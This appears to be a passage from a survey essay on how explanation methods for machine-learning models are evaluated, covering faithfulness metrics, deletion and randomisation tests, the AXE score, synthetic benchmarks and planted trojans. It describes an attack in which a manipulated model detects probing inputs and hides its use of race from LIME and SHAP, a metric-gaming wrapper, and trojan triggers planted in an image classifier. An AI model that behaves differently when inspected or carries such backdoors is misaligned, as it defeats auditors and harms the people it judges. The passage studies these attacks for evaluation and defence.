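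People can also have different aims when they use the same family of explanations. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give the example of age in counterfactual explanations. Someone who wants to know what to do differently has no use for a counterfactual in which she is younger. But someone who wants to contest the decision may need that counterfactual, because it is evidence of age discrimination. A benchmark that penalised changes to features people can't control would help the first person and harm the second.

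A more ambitious objection is that the methods share a deeper aim. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that many methods for explaining trained models approximate the model with something simpler near a given input. This common framework is useful for methods like LIME, but it fits a synthesised ideal applicant poorly, because that record doesn't approximate the model near any applicant.

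The same paper proves that no single method can approximate a model faithfully in every neighbourhood, meaning the range of inputs around the one being explained. The loan model refuses everyone within a plain distance of 0.5 from the refused applicant, so a faithful summary of its decisions there is that neither income nor pets makes a difference. Within a distance of 3, both make a difference. An evaluator can't say which summary is better without knowing which changes the user is interested in.

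### Faithfulness as a common criterion

All four kinds of explanation are supposed to reveal something about the model, so faithfulness is the obvious candidate for a common criterion and the best objection to the fourth premise.

In the loan example, however, checking faithfulness means something different for each explanation. The counterfactual and the adversarial example can be checked by running the model on the changed record. Checking the ideal applicant requires showing that no other realistic record gets a higher score. The prototype accurately summarizes whom the model refuses but not how it decides, because this model adds up two numbers and doesn't compare anyone with a typical case. The other three explanations are all true of the model. Checking faithfulness in this sense can rule out false explanations, but it can't determine which of several true ones is best.

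A stricter criterion would be how much of the model's rule someone can work out from the explanation. But explanations may be most informative in combination. Suppose the auditor knows that the model uses a weighted sum of income and pets, and that (5, 0) and (4, 2) are both exactly on the threshold. Two pets must then count as much as one unit of income. The auditor can work out the whole rule from the two records together, but not from either one alone. A ranking that scores each method separately would not measure this combined value.

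Existing measures of faithfulness are also much narrower than the concept. Comprehensiveness, one of the most widely used, is the fall in the model's confidence when all the words that a method highlights are removed from a text, and a larger fall counts as better. There is no obvious way to apply it to a prototype or an ideal applicant.

Comprehensiveness can mislead even for highlighted words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper placed around a classifier of film reviews. A second network recognised whether an input was a normal review, only its highlighted words or only the remaining words. The wrapper passed normal reviews to the original classifier, but for fragments it output whatever confidence would give the best score. With one highlighting method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions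 and highlights for normal reviews stayed the same. With randomly highlighted words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65.

The wrapper creates a new model, and the scores are correct for that model, but they describe how it handles fragments of reviews, which users have no reason to submit. Freiesleben and König argue that probing a model with inputs unlike its training data can help with debugging, but that for most purposes people want to know how it behaves on inputs it is qualified to handle. Even a purely technical measure of faithfulness therefore involves deciding what the explanation is for.

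People's preferences are another possible common criterion. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of animal photographs from those produced by ProtoPNet, RISE (an attribution method) and ACE (which looks for recurring visual concepts). ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. But this ranking measures plausibility, and some choices were strongly correlated with the features people expected to matter, such as a zebra's stripes. The researcher also converted all the outputs to one visual format, because their differences had confused people in a pilot study. This made the comparison fairer in one way, but it presumably also removed the comparison with a training image, which is the defining feature of a prototype explanation.

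Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside neural networks, has the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers score some methods by how well they reconstruct a network's activations and others by how much of a computation they cover. The survey lists as open questions how to compare methods with different goals fairly and whether such explanations have an objective ground truth.

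### Scoring a method on its own objective

Evaluations can also be circular, even when they compare methods from the same family. Stefanowski notes that many counterfactual methods include specific evaluation criteria in the objective they optimise. In the loan example, a method that minimises plain distance finds (5, 0), while a rival that minimises scaled distance finds (4, 2). Each gets the best possible result on the distance it minimises, so each developer could truthfully report beating the other. The results would show that both searches work, but would not settle the developers' disagreement about which distance is the right one.

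Keane and colleagues describe the same circular reasoning in published work. Researchers may argue, for example, that their generative method is good because it produces realistic counterfactuals, and then support the claim with a measure of realism. Keane and colleagues also give an example of how a favourable score can hide a flaw. For a recording of brain activity, a method designed to find close counterfactuals produced one at a distance of 3.88, while a real recording from the other class was 38.29 away. The generated counterfactual was closer, but it contained a spike that made it unlike real recordings.

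Wang and Wang observe that researchers introduced many metrics as by-products of their own methods, to show those methods' advantages. Freiesleben and König add that papers then apply the new standard to older methods designed for other purposes, which turns the benchmark into "advertisement space".

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) makes the circularity mathematically precise. Occlusion scores each word by how much the model's output changes when that word is deleted. One metric ranks the words by these same changes and measures how well the ranking correlates with the explanation's. Occlusion therefore gets a perfect correlation of 1 by definition, while LIME got 0.527 in the paper's experiment.

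For any metric, one can define a method that searches for the explanation with the best score. One can also turn any method into a metric by measuring how far an explanation is from that method's output, and the method will always get the best score on it. Zhou and Shah built a method that searches for explanations that score well on comprehensiveness and on a related metric, sufficiency, which tests how closely the model's output on the highlighted words alone matches its original output. The method ranks a sentence's words one at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Its comprehensiveness, averaged as more and more words are deleted, was 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of five existing methods.

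An explanation method can calculate its own comprehensiveness score and search for an explanation that scores higher, because the score depends only on the input, the model and the explanation, all of which the method has access to. A classifier can't do the same with accuracy, because it has no access to the labels of the test images.

An explanation that wins in this circular way isn't necessarily bad. Zhou and Shah's method also did better than LIME on a metric it hadn't optimised, the share of words that must be deleted to change the prediction (25.2% compared with 28.1%). This is only modest evidence, because both metrics reward finding words whose deletion affects the prediction. In a test where Zhou and Shah planted the correct answer in the data and no method could look it up, theirs was about as good as existing methods. They conclude that evaluations should show that an explanation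 measurably helps with something people need, such as auditing a model for fairness.

### Rankings for a stated question, user and task

The argument rules out any ranking of the four families that holds regardless of the task, but people can still compare them by choosing a task and seeing which explanations help. In the loan example, a different family does best on each of the following questions.

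| Who is asking | Question | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | What could I change to get the loan? | (5, 0) |
| An auditor | Does the model rely on something irrelevant? | (4, 2) |
| A new loan officer | Whom does the model usually refuse? | (3.5, 0) |
| The model's developer | What does the model treat as an ideal applicant? | (9, 2) |

Buchholz says that one can judge whether a method is suitable only after specifying what needs explaining, to whom and why. Freiesleben and König conclude that researchers should start with a purpose and derive the metric from it. Researchers can then use one benchmark to compare methods that share a purpose. In the simplest case, two methods estimate the same quantity, and the faster and more accurate one is better.

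An explanation's quality depends on the user as well as the question. Schuff and colleagues point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. But they argue that explanations will affect people with similar knowledge and goals in similar ways, so quality isn't a matter of individual taste. Researchers can therefore measure it objectively within such a group, though a result for developers may not hold for loan applicants.

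Some comparisons need very little of this information. The record (7, 0) would also get the applicant her loan, and the second model would approve it too, but it requires £20,000 more income than (5, 0) for no benefit. Anyone looking for the smallest sufficient change will prefer (5, 0), whichever of the two distances they use.

Keane and colleagues make the strongest practical case for standard benchmarks. Of the 100 counterfactual methods they surveyed, only 40 came with any comparative test, and only seven with a study in which people compared the method with another. Without shared measures, researchers have no good way to choose among so many methods. Keane and colleagues propose four: closeness, the number of changed features, the share of cases with a good counterfactual, and distance relative to the nearest real cases with a different outcome. Their proposal is compatible with the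 weaker conclusion because it covers only counterfactual methods and calls for experiments to establish which measures match people's judgments. A high score would then support a specific claim, such as that a method gives loan applicants counterfactuals they find acceptable. An auditor checking whether a model relies on pets would still need a different test.

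## What automatic scores can establish

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic scores for explanations. They sorted the scores into 41 groups but found no consensus on which to use. Feature attribution has the most developed scores, so it best shows how much a score can establish.

### Deletion tests

If an attribution method finds the features a model relies on, removing them should change the output more than removing other features. A deletion test checks this in four steps.

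1. The method ranks the features of an input, such as the words of a film review.
2. A program removes the highest-ranked k%.
3. The model processes what is left, and the program records how far the probability of the original prediction has fallen.
4. The program averages the fall over many inputs.

The result is AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), which Ju and colleagues define as

AOPC(k) = average of [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top k%)]

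where ŷ is the model's original prediction. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 for one review and from 0.80 to 0.60 for another, AOPC is (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. Higher is better. Other versions add the highest-ranked features to a blank input, or remove the lowest-ranked ones, which should barely affect the output.

The method that scores best can depend on how the program removes the features. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, deletes a word, Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE blanks out the other words in the sentence. The table gives each method's AOPC (higher is better) under three ways of altering the reviews.

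| Method | Delete high-ranked words | Replace high-ranked words | Blank out low-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method does best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are rather than how faithful either one is. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare methods. This seems too strong, because the tests would show if a method did no better than a random ranking under all three kinds of removal, and such a method would probably be useless.

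### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removing features also creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. Suppose the snow classifier labels a photograph "husky", and a heatmap wrongly highlights the animal's face. To test the heatmap, a program covers the face with a white square. The output may change to "wolf" because the square looks like snow, and the wrong heatmap would then get a good score.

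Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, the gaps should no longer distort its predictions.

One automatic test removes the features an explanation names, trains a new model without them and measures how far accuracy falls. But the new model isn't the one that needed explaining. Suppose a bank's records list each applicant's income in both pounds and euros, and its model uses only the column in pounds. A correct explanation names that column. When the column is removed, a new model can learn the same rule from the euros, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable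 Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, add that retraining takes a lot of computation, can't score an individual explanation and introduces new biases. For example, if a method removes the snow from every photograph of a wolf, the new model may learn to identify those photographs by the position of the blank area.

Newer tests remove only part of the highlighted area, which keeps the inputs closer to normal. Some also briefly retrain the model, so they again evaluate an altered version of it.

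Singh and colleagues identify two further problems with deletion tests. First, the tests assume only one correct explanation. If a photograph shows two huskies and the heatmap highlights one, deleting that husky may hardly change the output, because the model can still use the other. Second, the tests barely penalise heatmaps that highlight too much. Two heatmaps for the same image of a digit covered about 25% and 89% of it, yet both had a deletion score of 0.118.

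Singh and colleagues' own score, MSI, subtracts the highlighted share of the image. The smaller heatmap gets 0.864 − 0.247 = 0.617, and the larger one gets 0.868 − 0.887 = −0.019. MSI favours compact heatmaps, which are useful to a reader, but it would penalise a faithful heatmap of a model that uses most of the image. They also train an explanation method to maximise an approximation of MSI, so that method's MSI is circular evidence.

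### Randomisation and stability tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test that replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again, without removing any features. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so its explanations should change. Another version compares the original model's explanations with those of a model trained on randomly assigned labels.

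A method that only traced the outlines of objects would fail the test, because its heatmaps wouldn't depend on the model. Without the test, a viewer might well find these heatmaps convincing, since they would neatly outline the animal in every photograph.

Passing is much weaker evidence. The loan model from the previous section has gradients of 1 for income and ½ for pets. Suppose randomising the weights changes the score to −2 × income + 3 × pets, so the gradients become −2 and 3. A broken method that reversed every sign would return −1 and −½ for the original model, and 2 and −3 for the random one. Its explanations would change as much as the correct ones do, so it would pass despite being wrong about both models.

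Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a method is faithful. Failing it is evidence against the method, but not conclusive evidence, because an image network with random weights may still respond to edges, so faithful heatmaps of the trained and random networks could look alike. The evidence is strongest when a method gives the same explanations for models that clearly behave differently.

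Stability tests, by contrast, change the input slightly and penalize a method if its explanation changes a lot. Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Sinha and colleagues (2021) on the attribution methods LIME and Integrated Gradients. Replacing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by over 20%, although the model's predictions stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the explanation methods were fragile.

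However, the model may have reached its prediction differently, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues built a film review classifier in two parts. One part selects a few words from a review, and the other classifies the review from those words alone, so anyone can check which words it used. By replacing 10% of the words in each review, without changing its meaning or the prediction, they could make the classifier select entirely different words for 31.8% of the reviews. Replacing 20% raised the figure to 50.5%.

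Retraining a model can also change how its features rank in importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the rankings of similar measurements across 50 models trained on breast cancer data. It used SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed 48% of the time. For three other pairs, the figure was between 28% and 42%. A scientist who published one model's ranking as a finding about cancer would be reporting a result that depended on the training run. But each ranking could still be faithful to the model it came from, so the reversals don't show that SHAP is wrong about the models.

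### How far faithfulness scores agree

Scores that measure faithfulness well should usually rank explanation methods in the same order. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that applies the same faithfulness metrics to attribution methods for images and text. Shared metrics make results easier to compare, but the metrics can still conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that current metrics for tabular data didn't agree, which left users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another.

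More recent results are mixed. *DocXEval* (2026) compared scores on models that process documents. AOPC, sufficiency and three other faithfulness scores agreed strongly. A sixth correlated moderately with these five (around 0.5 to 0.65), and two more did not correlate with any other score. The strong agreement is less reassuring than it looks because AOPC and sufficiency both depend on removing part of the input, so a removal that distorts one may well distort the other.

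The amount of agreement also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a score for how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the model's outputs. It compares this score with others, including infidelity, which is

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change to the input x, s is the model's score, and φ is the list of attributions. The formula compares the change predicted from the attributions with the actual change, so lower is better. The rank correlation between the new score and infidelity was only 0.120 across all datasets and models together, and 0.433 within a single dataset, model and data split. The higher figure is more relevant because people usually choose between explanation methods for a particular model, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement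 between the two scores.

Some disagreement between automatic scores is unavoidable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. To see how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree, suppose a classifier starts with a probability of 0.5 that a review is positive. It adds 0.3 if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and 0.1 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words gets 0.9.

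| Highlighted word | Output with only this word | Output without this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| funny | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency correctly ranks "superb" higher, because that word alone preserves most of the output. Comprehensiveness correctly ranks "funny" higher, because "brilliant" can replace "superb" but no other word can replace "funny".

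Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to test, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They think the setting has to justify these choices. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and find that the purpose of the notice supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved.

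### AXE: scoring without altered inputs

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a score that requires neither altered inputs nor a correct explanation to compare against. It applies only to feature attributions for tabular data.

- *Local contextualisation*: the score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
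- *Model relativism*: the score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Of the eight existing scores compared with AXE, six check an explanation against a fixed answer, such as the weights of a linear model, and violate the first two principles. The other two, PGI and PGU, violate the third. PGI alters the features an explanation ranks highest and measures the change in the output, and PGU does the same with the lowest-ranked features.

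AXE tests whether the highest-ranked features predict the model's output.

1. For one record, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k records in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original record from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every record and report the share of correct predictions.

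Suppose a model approves loans on income alone, and n is 1. If an explanation names income, the neighbours are people with similar incomes, and the model will treat most of them the same way. If it names the number of pets, the neighbours' incomes vary widely, so their outcomes predict the applicant's poorly.

Rawal and colleagues show AXE's advantage over PGI with a model that outputs 1 whenever a feature X₁ is above zero and ignores another feature, X₂. For a point at (2, 2), AXE was close to 1 when the explanation named X₁ and about 0.5 when it named X₂, whatever the value of k. PGI was zero for both explanations until the changes to the point were large enough to push X₁ below zero. By then, many of the altered points no longer resembled the data.

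They then compared the scores on four datasets, using two kinds of model and seven explanation methods, one of which produced random explanations. AXE gave broadly similar results for different values of k. The random explanations ranked particularly high on PGI and PGU, which is strong evidence against using those two scores in this setting.

Scores for individual explanations are less reliable. For one diabetes prediction, AXE scored SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. The test used five neighbours, so the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is a single neighbour.

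### Explanations that hide a protected attribute

LIME and SHAP explain a model by altering its inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020) that adds a classifier to detect altered inputs. The model can then use race, for example, to decide real cases but switch to a harmless feature when LIME or SHAP is testing it, so the explanation names the harmless feature. Geirhos and colleagues used a similar trick to fake feature visualisations.

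Ju and colleagues point out that the attack fails if the person using the explanation method knows the model's structure. A developer usually knows it, but an outside auditor may not.

Rawal and colleagues tested whether AXE could detect the deception in ten manipulated models for lending and criminal justice. They wrote the explanations by hand. The true ones named the protected attribute (race or gender), and the false ones named a harmless feature. A score passed if its average for the true explanations was higher than for each kind of false one. AXE passed for all ten models, PGI for seven and PGU for three. The true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000 on AXE, and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765.

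A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), applies the same ideas to a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently. It considers two linear models that make similar predictions, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Scores that check only the order and signs of the attributions treat the two models as having the same correct explanation, although the first relies more heavily on its first feature.

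The follow-up reports that AXE detects manipulated explanations "with a 100% success rate". Its results table repeats the 2025 figures, so the result comes from the same ten cases and is not a replication.

The test was also easy for AXE, because each model decided real cases by a single attribute. Its decisions for some people were therefore an excellent guide to its decisions for others with the same attribute. An auditor who suspected discrimination could learn much the same by checking how well race predicts the decisions, without an explanation method. The result shows that PGI and PGU are vulnerable to this attack, but it is weak evidence of how well AXE works on models that combine many features.

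### What AXE assumes

AXE assumes that an explanation should list the features that best predict the model's output. But a feature can predict the output without affecting it. If a model uses income in pounds, an explanation that lists income in euros gets the same AXE score as one that lists income in pounds, even though changing the euro column wouldn't change the output.

A feature can also affect the output without predicting it, like the suppressor X₂ in Haufe and colleagues' example. With n = 1, AXE would give a low score to an explanation that named X₂, which is consistent with their disputed view that explanations should not credit suppressors.

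AXE also ignores the size and sign of each attribution once it has selected the top features. With n = 1, attributions of 0.99 and 0.01 get the same score as 0.51 and 0.49, and reversing every sign makes no difference. AXE therefore has a version of the problem that Rawal and colleagues criticise in other scores, which is failing to distinguish between different explanations. They suggest averaging over every value of n, which accounts for the whole ranking but still ignores sizes and signs.

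Metrics that don't use ground truth can also be cheated. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and the records contain ten independent features that have nothing to do with its decisions. For any one of these features, the majority outcome among an applicant's five nearest neighbours on that feature has about a 50% chance of matching her own. A dishonest method could try all ten and name one that happens to match. It would find one for 1 − (½)¹⁰, or about 99.9%, of applicants, so it could get a nearly perfect AXE score with explanations that are all false.

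### Applying the tests to other kinds of explanation

Deletion tests, infidelity and AXE all need a score or rank for each input feature. The four families of explanation don't supply one, and converting them loses information. For the refused loan applicant, one counterfactual might raise her income from £40,000 to £50,000 and another to £90,000. Ranking the features by how much they changed puts income first in both cases. A deletion test would score the two explanations equally, although one requires a raise five times as large.

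A heatmap of a prototype's best match shows where the match is but leaves out the training example. An adversarial example can be turned into a map of the altered pixels, but the map doesn't show how they changed. A synthesised image of what a unit responds to doesn't explain any particular input, so there is no input to delete pixels from.

Some of AXE's principles don't transfer either. Local contextualisation doesn't apply to an image that describes a unit in general. On-manifold evaluation would rule out many adversarial examples, whose purpose is to show how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Model relativism does apply to all four families, because an explanation that stays the same whatever the model does can't reveal anything about the model.

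The randomisation test is the easiest to transfer, since it only compares explanations before and after a change to the model. It could also help identify detail that comes from a generator. An evaluator could randomise the weights of the explained network, keep the generator unchanged, and synthesise the image again. If a robin on a branch still appears, it probably came from the generator. Prototypes that only summarise a dataset would fail the test, because the selected cases don't depend on the model.

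### Rejecting methods and comparing variants

Automatic scores are most convincing as evidence against a method. If explanations hardly change when the model does, or a method can't beat random rankings under several kinds of feature removal, a developer has good reason to stop using it. A high score is harder to interpret, because a method can get one by resembling the test or by optimising for it.

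Developers can also use scores to compare variants of a method, provided everything else stays the same. Suppose a developer speeds up LIME by testing fewer random deletions for each input. She can run both versions on the same model and inputs, with the same removal procedure. If their scores are nearly equal, she has some evidence that the faster version loses little on that measure. She should choose the removal procedure before seeing the results, so that she can't pick the one that favours her version.

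*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that earlier work largely overlooked the need for consistent experimental settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where their results differ. For example, if the faster version of LIME matched the original on sufficiency but did worse on comprehensiveness, it might still be finding words that support the prediction on their own while missing others that the model also relies on.

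## Benchmarks with a known answer built in

Automatic scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary model. Researchers can instead decide part of the answer in advance. They can generate the data, so they know which features determine the labels, or plant a flaw in the model, so they know what an explanation should uncover.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

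*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a benchmark that controls the data by using computer-generated birds. Turbé and colleagues used it to score prototype models. The benchmark works in five steps.

1. *Design the species.* Every bird has the same body and five parts. There are 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail, which makes 2,592 combinations. The researchers chose 50 of these at random as species.
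2. *Draw the birds.* A program produces 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.
3. *Train a classifier, partly on incomplete birds.* If a bird has no beak, every species that matches its other parts counts as correct.
4. *Remove one part at a time* from each test image and measure how far the classifier's score for the species falls. The fall is the part's importance.
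5. *Convert the explanation* into an importance for each part, and compare the two.

Ordinary deletion tests can produce images unlike any the classifier was trained on. The third step avoids this problem by training the classifier on incomplete birds, so a bird with a missing wing is not an unfamiliar input.

For a heatmap, the conversion adds up the scores of all the pixels within each part. Suppose one bird gives these results.

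| Part | Fall in the classifier's score | Share of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 40% |
| Wings | 4 | 30% |
| Feet | 3 | 5% |
| Eyes | 2 | 10% |
| Tail | 1 | 15% |

*Correctness* compares the two rankings:

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation)

The heatmap swaps the feet and the tail, so the rank correlation is 0.6 and correctness is 0.8. A random ranking would average a correctness of 0.5, so ST-ProtoPNet's score of 0.52 in Turbé and colleagues' tests was barely better than chance.

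*Completeness* requires a list of important parts, which the program gets by applying a threshold to the heatmap. At a threshold of 12%, the list contains the beak, wings and tail. The program then checks whether the classifier still predicts the same species when only these parts remain, whether it predicts a different one when they are removed, and whether the list includes a set of parts that is enough to identify the species. A heatmap could pass all three checks by highlighting everything, so a fourth score penalises it for highlighting parts or background objects that hardly affect the classifier.

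*Contrastivity* uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. The explanation for each species should give more weight to its own parts. Random explanations would be right about half the time, but identical explanations for both species score zero. This may be why PIP-Net scored 0.00 in Turbé and colleagues' tests.

Hesse and colleagues applied these scores to 24 combinations of model and explanation method. Every method was weak on correctness, and many found the important areas but couldn't reliably rank them. The order of the methods also changed from one network to another. BagNet, a network that judges small patches of the image separately and combines the results, had the highest average score. This may partly reflect the benchmark's assumption that each part of the image counts separately. Removing one part at a time measures importance properly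 only if that assumption holds, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it need not hold for real models.

They also warn that comparisons between different kinds of explanation are not entirely fair, since there may be no single correct way to convert each kind. They tested ProtoPNet separately by checking whether the matched patch and its prototype showed the same part of the bird. The two showed the same part in only 510 of 1,000 cases, and 26.3% of the matched patches didn't touch any bird part.

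Another test evaluated a counterfactual method that swaps regions between pictures of two species until the classifier's output changes. Even when the birds faced the same way and differed in only one part, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between regions that didn't show the same part. Hesse and colleagues consider such swaps meaningless to people. But the network may treat a patch near the eye and a patch of neck as interchangeable, so this is a test of plausibility.

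### Has the model learned the designer's rule?

The designer of a dataset knows which features determine the labels, but the model may have learned another rule that fits the data equally well. Suppose a classifier could identify a bird species either by its combination of beak and wings or by its combination of feet and tail. If it uses the beak and wings, an explanation that names the feet and tail is wrong, even though those parts are enough to identify the species.

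FunnyBirds partly protects against this. For the check on sufficient parts, Hesse and colleagues exclude birds that the classifier gets wrong, but a correct answer doesn't reveal which pair of parts the classifier used. The other checks protect better because they run the classifier on the altered bird. If the classifier ignores the feet and tail, removing them won't change its answer, and an explanation that credits them will fail.

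*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shared challenge platform for explanation methods, in which the correct explanations are known from the data. Researchers upload the code of an explanation method, the platform runs it on a fixed model and hidden test images, and a leaderboard shows the scores. In one task, the model distinguishes images with a T-shaped pattern at the top left from images with an L-shaped pattern at the bottom right. In another, it distinguishes round from irregular artificial lesions on scans of healthy brains. In both tasks, the correct explanation is the set of pixels that make up the shapes or lesions.

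Clark and colleagues say that a model might use only some of these pixels and be equally correct. For example, it could look only for the T and answer "L" whenever the T is missing. The T and the L together cover 512 pixels. If a faithful heatmap highlights only the 256 pixels of the T, about half of its top 512 pixels will be correct, a precision of about 0.5. The platform therefore also reports the share of the heatmap's total importance that falls on correct pixels, which is 1 for this heatmap. But a heatmap that highlights only the L, which the model ignores, would also get 1.

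The platform also penalises any importance given to suppressors, such as age in the blood pressure example. Haufe, one of its designers, argues that explanations shouldn't credit suppressors. Clark and colleagues say that a model should ideally learn only the intended patterns, but that in practice models use suppressors too. An explanation that correctly shows a model's use of suppressors therefore loses points.

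Treating the rule that generated the data as the correct explanation is riskier when the model performs badly. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) generated 4,082 tabular datasets from known rules and selected 11 that ranged from easy to hard for a standard model. The main score measures whether an explanation names the features in the rule. It gives more weight to harder datasets, where the model is presumably least likely to have learned the rule, and the paper doesn't describe any check that the model learned it.

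Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the answer from the trained model's responses, as FunnyBirds does. They extend the method to silhouettes, time series and tables. To make a time series, they trace a bird's outline and record how far each point is from the centre, so removing the wings changes the corresponding stretch of the series. Their time-series classifier performed poorly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63. They argue that this doesn't matter because the benchmark depends only on which parts the classifier responds to, whether or not its prediction is right.

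The benchmark for tabular data uses a network trained on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the network's output when the feature falls by one step. The main score, similarity, takes the smaller of the true and estimated shares of importance for each feature and adds them up. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an explanation gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, similarity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

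| Data | Best method by similarity | Worst method by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is circular, because the benchmark defines a feature's importance as the model's response to a change of 0.01, which is almost what the gradient measures. LIME scored worst, but it estimates something else, the effect of removing a feature. Taking the known answer from the model ensures that the benchmark tests explanations of that model, but the designer still has to choose which change to measure.

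In *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) go further and construct the image classifier themselves, so they know exactly which rule it follows and what each pixel contributes. Attribution methods highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some of them affected the output, and didn't show when a classification depended on the absence of a feature. It is less clear whether these results apply to models that learned their own rules.

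### Finding trojans in image classifiers

A planted flaw gives every kind of explanation the same task, and nobody has to convert the explanations to a common format first.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier, four of each of three types. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong output when a particular trigger appears. The team relabelled between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,500 of the training images for each trojan, then trained the network for two more rounds.

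| Type | Example of a trigger | Wrong output | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn to look like elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the scene | Cicada | 30.8% |

One benchmark tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, which gave them a large advantage. A good heatmap should highlight the patch. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the model.

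The other nine methods had to synthesise the trigger without such images. Four were versions of activation maximisation, and the rest came from research on attacks and included searches for feature-level adversarial examples. The researchers showed people ten images from each method and asked them to choose the real trigger from eight options. They recruited 1,000 participants, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

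Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time, and none worked for the style trojans. The best methods were two kinds of feature-level adversary, one version of activation maximisation applied to the output for the wrong class, and SNAFUE, a new method that looks for real image patches that have a similar effect to the synthesised ones. Visualising inner units worked less well than visualising the output. People were most accurate when they saw all the images together, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

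The results therefore somewhat favour adversarial methods over most forms of activation maximisation for this task. They don't cover prototypes or counterfactuals, although Bender and colleagues tested counterfactuals in a similar way, using a gain score and a planted copyright tag. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than real debugging, because someone who sees a vague grey prong might choose "fork" from a list of eight objects but be unable to think of it without the list.

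### Cues that the user does not suspect

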